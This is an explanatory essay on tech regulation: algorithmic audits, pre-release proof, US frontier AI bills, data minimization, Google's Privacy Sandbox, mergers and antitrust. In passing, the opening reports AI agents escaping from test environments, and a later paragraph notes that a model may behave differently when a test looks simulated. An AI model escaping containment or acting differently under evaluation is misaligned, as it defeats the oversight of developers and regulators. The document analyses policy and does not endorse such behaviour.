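The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). By early December the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from test environments, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). If they are right, the Act may not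 apply to models during testing, when these incidents occurred.

### The case against audits

Kak and Myers West distinguish three kinds of algorithmic audit. A company can audit its own system, it can pay a firm such as Deloitte or PwC to do so, or journalists or researchers who have no contract with the company can audit the system. They praise independent audits for exposing bias in facial analysis and in software that courts and police use. But they worry that lawmakers have made audits the main answer to harmful AI.

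One objection to audits is that nobody agrees what auditors should look for. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires large platforms to commission audits, but it describes the harms so broadly that the company or its auditor can choose to examine the least embarrassing ones. Deloitte proposed to use its own methods where the law named none. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would refuse to audit Facebook because its harms were too varied and diffuse for any template. Kak and Myers West prefer inspections like the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel site Trivago. The regulator was investigating whether Trivago had broken a particular law, and it could weigh the algorithm alongside other evidence.

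"Confronting Tech Power" also objects that audits prescribe a process without forbidding anything. A company can test a hiring tool for bias, write up the results and go on selling it. An audit may improve the accuracy of a police facial recognition system without anyone asking whether the police should have it. This makes audits easy for the industry to accept. In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that binding rules were premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks.

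The work of finding harm also falls on the wrong people. Laws that give researchers access to company data depend on universities and charities having the time and money to do this work, and let companies decide who counts as a researcher. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Kak and Myers West still want data access and legal protection for researchers, but as an addition to firm rules.

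Audit researchers reply, with good reason, that audits can be improved. In "Who Audits the Auditors?" (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed the field and found many of the same faults. They proposed making audits compulsory and independent, setting clear standards, publishing the findings and accrediting the auditors. Raji and Buolamwini had already shown that outsiders can change products. Their 2019 paper "Actionable Auditing" retested facial analysis software from three companies that had done badly in an earlier independent audit. All three had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of these women's faces.

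That audit had an unusually clear standard, since the software either identified a person's gender as labelled or did not, and few questions about a chatbot are so simple. But Kak and Myers West's stronger claim, that audits displace bans, is doubtful as a general rule. It fits Washington State's facial recognition law, but the EU passed its audit requirement in 2022 and banned several uses of AI two years later.

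### Who checks the proof?

Kak and Myers West would rather make companies show that their systems are fit for release. They do not explain in detail who would judge the evidence. A company could run the tests itself, hire a firm or give officials access, and each of these looks much like an audit. The same test results might even be used both to show fitness for release and to complete an audit.

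When the evidence is poor, an ordinary audit rule lets a company sell its model until somebody finds a fault and has the power to act on it. If the company bears the burden of proof, it can't sell the model until an authority is satisfied. The company loses money while doubts remain, which gives it a reason to produce better evidence.

Kak and Myers West compare AI with medicine, food and finance, but these industries handle proof differently. In the United States, a drug company pays for its own trials, and the Food and Drug Administration examines the data and approves the drug for a particular condition. Most food goes on sale without prior approval, and companies may decide for themselves that many ingredients are "generally recognized as safe". In finance, listed companies pay private firms to audit their accounts, while government examiners work inside the largest banks. Medicine best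 supports the demand for proof, and finance relies on the kind of hired auditor that they distrust.

Drug regulation is an imperfect precedent for requiring companies to show that an AI model is not harmful before they release it. A drug trial tests whether a treatment helps people with a particular disease more than it harms them. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses to test, so proof before release lacks a standard of harm, just as audits do. A regulator could set limits on a few severe dangers, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and leave bias in lending to the rules on lenders. Tests might still mislead the regulator if a model behaves differently when its situation appears simulated.

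Approval would also be expensive, so it could entrench the largest companies, as Kak and Myers West complain audits may do. Google can afford years of testing more easily than a start-up can. Requiring approval only for the most powerful models would reduce this problem, because their developers are already rich.

### Emotion recognition

A ban avoids the difficulty of proof. Kak and Myers West say nobody should use software that supposedly reads emotions, least of all employers. They consider the science bogus and the results discriminatory, and they argue that employers have no right to probe workers' inner lives for profit. That last argument would apply even if the software worked, so passing an audit would not answer it.

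The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) listed emotion recognition among the systems that needed transparency rules. The final Act went further and banned it in workplaces and schools from February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Shops, advertisers and border guards may still use it, subject to other rules. The ban is also limited to systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it may not apply to an employer who uses a language model to judge the mood of workers' written messages, although the intrusion is much the same.

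### The American bills

Three bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets binding safety standards and can block a release |
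| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Must approve an advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |

The MONITOR Act is closest to Kak and Myers West's principle, because developers cannot release a model without approval. The SAFE AI Act is better on who checks the proof. Its evaluators, who would resemble the examiners inside large banks, would test models before companies used them internally, a stage that the European law may miss. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

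A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026) that officials could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law.

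The White House has relied on promises from companies. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the White House's 2026 order on frontier models expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their safety controls, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards exist, and they will set the standards themselves. This is the kind of arrangement Kak and Myers West object to. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for compulsory, independent audits and binding government standards, which suggests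 that many campaigners see no need to choose between audits and binding standards.

Regulators can also use existing law. Kak and Myers West cite an early 2023 blog post in which the FTC said it could already act against generative AI that helped fraud, caused substantial injury or came with false claims. In October 2026 CBS News, in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", reported that the agency was investigating both companies for possible breaches of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The investigation supports Kak and Myers West's view that regulators need not wait for a new statute. But the FTC began it after the models were on sale, and the agency bears the burden of proof.

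## Data minimization, merger control and antitrust

Kak and Myers West want to restrict technology companies before harm occurs, starting with data. They write that "data policy is AI policy", because AI systems combine data, models and computing power, and a company that cannot get the data cannot build the system. An employer barred from recording workers' faces or voices, for example, has no data for software that judges their moods. The argument is strongest for systems that run on personal records, such as targeted advertising and workplace monitoring, and weaker for language models, which learn mainly from text.

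### From necessity to bright lines

Data minimization limits what data a company may collect, what it may use the data for, and how long it may keep them. For example, an online pharmacy needs a customer's address to deliver a prescription, but it could not also ask for the customer's salary, use the address to sell advertising, or keep the address for decades.

The GDPR contains all of these limits. A company must be able to show that its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to a stated purpose, even if the user has clicked "agree". Kak and Myers West approve of the principle but think regulators have barely enforced it. "Necessary" is open to argument, and an advertising company can say it needs almost everything it collects. Overworked regulators seldom settle such arguments. In one of the few exceptions, Sweden's data protection authority stopped a school from using facial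 recognition to take attendance because this was disproportionate.

The EU's Court of Justice has since read the law more strictly. In July 2023 it ruled that Meta's commercial interest in personalized advertising did not entitle it to process users' data without their consent. In October 2024 it held that data minimization bars a social network from using all the data it has on a person for targeted advertising, without limits on time or type. A general standard can therefore produce a firm rule, but this one came more than six years after the GDPR began to apply.

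A bright-line rule avoids most of this argument. If the law bans behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements according to what a person has done online, a regulator has to prove only that the company did it. Kak and Myers West favour such bans, along with bans on collecting biometric data in workplaces and schools. But a simple rule also catches harmless cases. A ban on biometric data at work would cover a fingerprint lock on a hospital's drug cabinet unless legislators wrote an exception, and companies can dispute what each exception covers.

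### Toxic competition

Privacy advocates and competition authorities can want opposite things. To help small advertising companies compete with Google, an authority might give them more data about people. Kak and Myers West respond to this conflict with an argument from the law professors Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi that competition can be toxic. When advertisers pay for a service, competition may be "about us, not for us", as Stucke puts it, with companies trying to track users more closely and keep them online longer.

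But Kak and Myers West also argue that Big Tech can invade people's privacy because it faces too little competition, citing a UK market study in support. The two claims are compatible if they refer to competition for different customers. Competition for users can improve privacy when people notice the difference and can switch, while competition for advertisers rewards whichever company knows most about users. Breaking up Google might increase both kinds of competition, so doing it without a privacy law could leave people under more surveillance.

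### Google's Privacy Sandbox

The main test of these ideas concerns cookies, small pieces of information that websites store in a visitor's browser. A newspaper's website sets first-party cookies, for example to keep a reader logged in. Advertising companies whose material appears on the page set third-party cookies, which let them recognize the same reader on other sites. In 2020 Google announced that it would remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser within two years and replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. One of these, Topics, would have let advertisers see a person's general interests without giving them a list of the sites that person had visited.

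Publishers complained that they would lose advertising income while Google could still target people with data from its own services. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, opened an investigation in January 2021. Chrome accounted for around half or more of page views, so publishers could not ignore the change. The CMA feared that Google would keep the ability to track users while denying it to rivals, favour its own advertising business through the browser's design, and give users too little choice about their data.

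In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google and closed the investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law. Google promised to consult other companies, not to favour its own advertising business, and to limit its use of personal data for advertising once the cookies had gone. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, ING Bank, with help from a technical consultancy, monitored whether Google kept its promises on data use and discrimination.

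Kak and Myers West contrast two remedies. Competition authorities would usually treat Google's data as a resource that rivals need and make Google share it, which would give more companies access to details about each person. Kak and Myers West would instead stop everyone, including Google, from collecting the data for advertising. Google and newspapers would then both have to choose advertisements by other means, such as the subject of the page. Kak and Myers West also doubt that anyone could check Google's promises without expensive and untested inspection tools.

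The supervision had some effect. The CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023) records that Google changed one tool after hearing that it might put smaller companies at a disadvantage. ING Bank identified no breaches in its published assessments. But the most important promise, to limit Google's own use of data, would have taken effect only when Google removed the cookies. Google never removed them, so ING Bank's ability to enforce that promise was never tested.

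In July 2024 Google said it would let users choose whether to keep third-party cookies, and in April 2025 it also dropped its plan for a new prompt. On 17 October 2025 it announced that it was retiring Topics and several other tools. The CMA (2025) released Google from its commitments the same day, reasoning that its concerns had all depended on Google removing the cookies. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation had opposed the release, partly because Google might change its mind again. MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* (2025) reported that the complainant, Movement for an Open Web, nevertheless called the decision a victory.

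Kak and Myers West had predicted that the Privacy Sandbox would damage both privacy and competition. The damage to competition did not happen, because Google's rivals kept their cookies, although the CMA noted that Google still has general data advantages. But keeping the cookies also let companies go on tracking people as before. The UK's privacy regulator, which had worked with the CMA throughout, was "far from enthused" by Google's decision, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month*. The two regulators cooperated, as Kak and Myers West recommend, but neither had a rule to stop all companies from tracking people, and only that would have served both privacy and competition.

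Such a rule would cost publishers money. PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results* reports that, in test results the CMA published in June 2025, publishers earned around 30 per cent less per advertisement shown without third-party cookies, even with the new tools. *Independence for Whom and from Whom* (Koran, 2025), an article for an advertising industry group, adds that spending fell most steeply on remarketing, which shows people advertisements for things they have already looked at. These figures probably overstate the cost of a general ban, because Google had switched off the cookies for only a small share of Chrome users and advertisers could move their spending to the rest.

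### Buying data by buying companies

A company can also obtain data by acquiring another company that holds it. Kak and Myers West list ten "data mergers" between 2007 and 2022, beginning with Google's $3.1 billion purchase of DoubleClick, whose software helped publishers sell advertising space. At the time, Google stressed that its privacy policy forbade it to combine its own data with data from other websites. It dropped this restriction in 2016, when it had more market power and less reason to fear losing users. It could then link a person's activity across its services to the advertisements they saw elsewhere.

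The FTC had approved the deal in December 2007. It wrote in its closing statement that it had examined whether the merger might reduce privacy as an aspect of quality, and that the evidence did not support this. Kak and Myers West are therefore not quite right to write that the FTC chose not to consider harm to privacy. A better criticism is that it left Google free to change its policy after the merger.

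Facebook's purchase of Onavo in 2013 fits the argument more closely. Onavo ran a virtual private network, an app that sends a phone's internet traffic through the provider's servers. This let Facebook see which other apps people used and how fast those apps were growing. Kak and Myers West say this information played a significant part in Facebook's decision to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Facebook later paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install a rebranded version of the Onavo app, until Apple blocked it. A merger review that looked only at market shares would have missed the danger, because Onavo was not a social network.

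Sometimes the underlying problem is a gap in privacy law. When Amazon bought the healthcare company One Medical, two FTC commissioners warned that US health privacy rules do not protect "de-identified" data, from which a company has removed details such as names. Amazon could use these data to its own advantage. Blocking the merger would have kept the data from Amazon, but One Medical or another buyer could still have exploited them.

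### The antitrust bills

American authorities normally have to prove that a merger would harm competition. Kak and Myers West support a package of bills that would reverse this burden for the largest platforms and restrict how they treat companies that depend on them. The main proposals were:

| Bill | What it would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | Presume that a dominant platform's purchase of a competitor is illegal | Facebook would have had to justify buying WhatsApp |
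| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Ban "self-preferencing", in which a platform favours its own products | Amazon could not rank its own brands above similar goods from other sellers |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Separate business lines that create a conflict of interest | Amazon might have to choose between running a marketplace and selling on it |
| ACCESS Act | Require platforms to transfer users' data on request and connect with rival services | A user could leave Facebook and still message friends there |

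The ACCESS Act shows how privacy and competition rules can support each other. Connecting two services means passing personal data between them, so the bill would have barred the large platforms from commercially exploiting that data.

Kak and Myers West describe the package as "before Congress", but the 117th Congress had ended on 3 January 2023, three months before they published. Two modest bills had become law, one raising fees for large mergers and the other letting states keep their antitrust cases in the courts they choose. The rest lapsed when that Congress ended and had to be reintroduced. Senators reintroduced the self-preferencing bill in June 2023, but it did not reach a vote in the 118th Congress either.

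Kak and Myers West blame lobbying. They cite the Connected Commerce Council, which claimed to speak for 5,000 small businesses that opposed the bills. Amazon and Google funded the council, and many of its listed members had never heard of it.

The EU did pass comparable rules in its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. Gatekeepers may not combine personal data from different services without users' consent, and they must offer users who refuse a less personalized but equivalent service. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting personalized advertising and paying a subscription. The act also requires large search engines to share anonymized search data with rivals, so European lawmakers adopted both remedies that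 Kak and Myers West contrast.

### Objections

Many antitrust scholars defend the consumer welfare standard, which Kak and Myers West consider a poor fit for free services. Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, and several colleagues argued in *Requiem for a Paradox* (2019) that it gives courts a single goal they can test with economic evidence. If judges also had to weigh political power, jobs and the survival of small firms, they could justify almost any decision, and customers might pay more to keep inefficient companies in business. Defenders add that the standard already covers quality and innovation as well as price.

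The DoubleClick case supports this last point, since the FTC treated privacy as an aspect of quality. But a loss of privacy is much harder to measure than a price rise, so the authority that has to prove it will usually lose. Reversing the burden of proof for the largest platforms would help without abandoning the standard. The case for banning all self-preferencing is weaker. Kak and Myers West cite a study that found Amazon ranking its own brands above similar products, but shoppers may benefit if those brands are cheaper.

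Economists have found that privacy rules can hurt small companies. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the rate of new arrivals. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, and that the market became more concentrated. The increase in concentration fits Kak and Myers West's warning that restrictions on third parties strengthen Google. A ban covering first-party data would treat Google and its rivals more equally, but it would not help small shops that rely on targeted advertisements to find customers.

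Others fear that strict merger control weakens American companies. Kak and Myers West list Amazon's attempt to buy iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, because the machines map people's homes. Amazon gave up in January 2024 after the European Commission objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by Picea, its Chinese manufacturer. Chinese competitors were already taking its customers, so Amazon might not have saved it, but regulators should consider the risk of weakening a company when they oppose a deal. A law limiting what a vacuum cleaner may record and send to its maker would protect people's privacy at home whoever owned iRobot, which is a good argument for putting data minimization ahead of merger control.

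### What courts and legislatures have done

The FTC and the Justice Department issued new merger guidelines in December 2023 that lowered the level of concentration at which the agencies presume a merger is harmful and added guidance on platforms. Ferguson kept the guidelines when he became FTC chair in 2025. They came close to what Kak and Myers West had asked for, but they only explain how the agencies judge mergers and do not bind the courts.

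The major lawsuits have had mixed results. In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues counted the cases against Google and Meta as major wins and welcomed the government's demand that Google sell Chrome. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini assistant, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors, partly because AI chatbots had begun to challenge it. Kak and Myers West distrust data sharing as a remedy, although access to search data may help a chatbot company more than a ban on collecting the data would.

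In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for advertising technology. She did not find that Google's purchase of DoubleClick was itself unlawful. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange, but at the closing hearing in November 2025 she worried about how long a sale would take.

Meta won its case that month. The FTC wanted to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed. Critics of antitrust can point out that the market changed without a break-up, but the ruling also supports Kak and Myers West's preference for stopping mergers early. Eleven years after Facebook bought WhatsApp, a court could no longer easily tell what competition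 would have looked like without the deal.

Privacy law has advanced mainly in the states. Congress did not pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, the 2022 bill that Kak and Myers West praised, and a successor stalled in 2024. About 20 states had general privacy laws by the start of 2026, but most let companies collect whatever they need for purposes they have disclosed. Maryland's stricter law, which took effect in October 2025, lets companies collect only what they reasonably need to provide the product a customer has requested, and it bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent. This is close to the combination of general limits and outright bans that Kak and Myers West wanted.

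### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Antitrust law may also hinder AI safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

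The subscribers first have to prove that an agreement existed. Executives who express similar opinions in public have not necessarily agreed on anything, and the law generally protects companies that campaign together for new legislation. The legal risk depends on what the companies promise each other. Sharing a warning about a security flaw should rarely cause trouble, and courts weigh the benefits of common safety tests against any harm to competition. A promise to delay new models would be much harder to defend, because it limits what customers can buy. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument and held that competitors cannot defend such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

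An antitrust exemption could reduce the pressure on companies to race each other, but it could also let the largest developers delay costly improvements or agree on standards that keep newcomers out. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026). Guidance could settle the easy cases, such as sharing information about flaws, but it would not protect companies that agreed to a joint pause from private lawsuits.

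Kak and Myers West's distrust of self-regulation suggests that the government should impose any slowdown. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and officials can apply the same limit to developers that would never have joined a voluntary pact. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but the bill is still a discussion draft.
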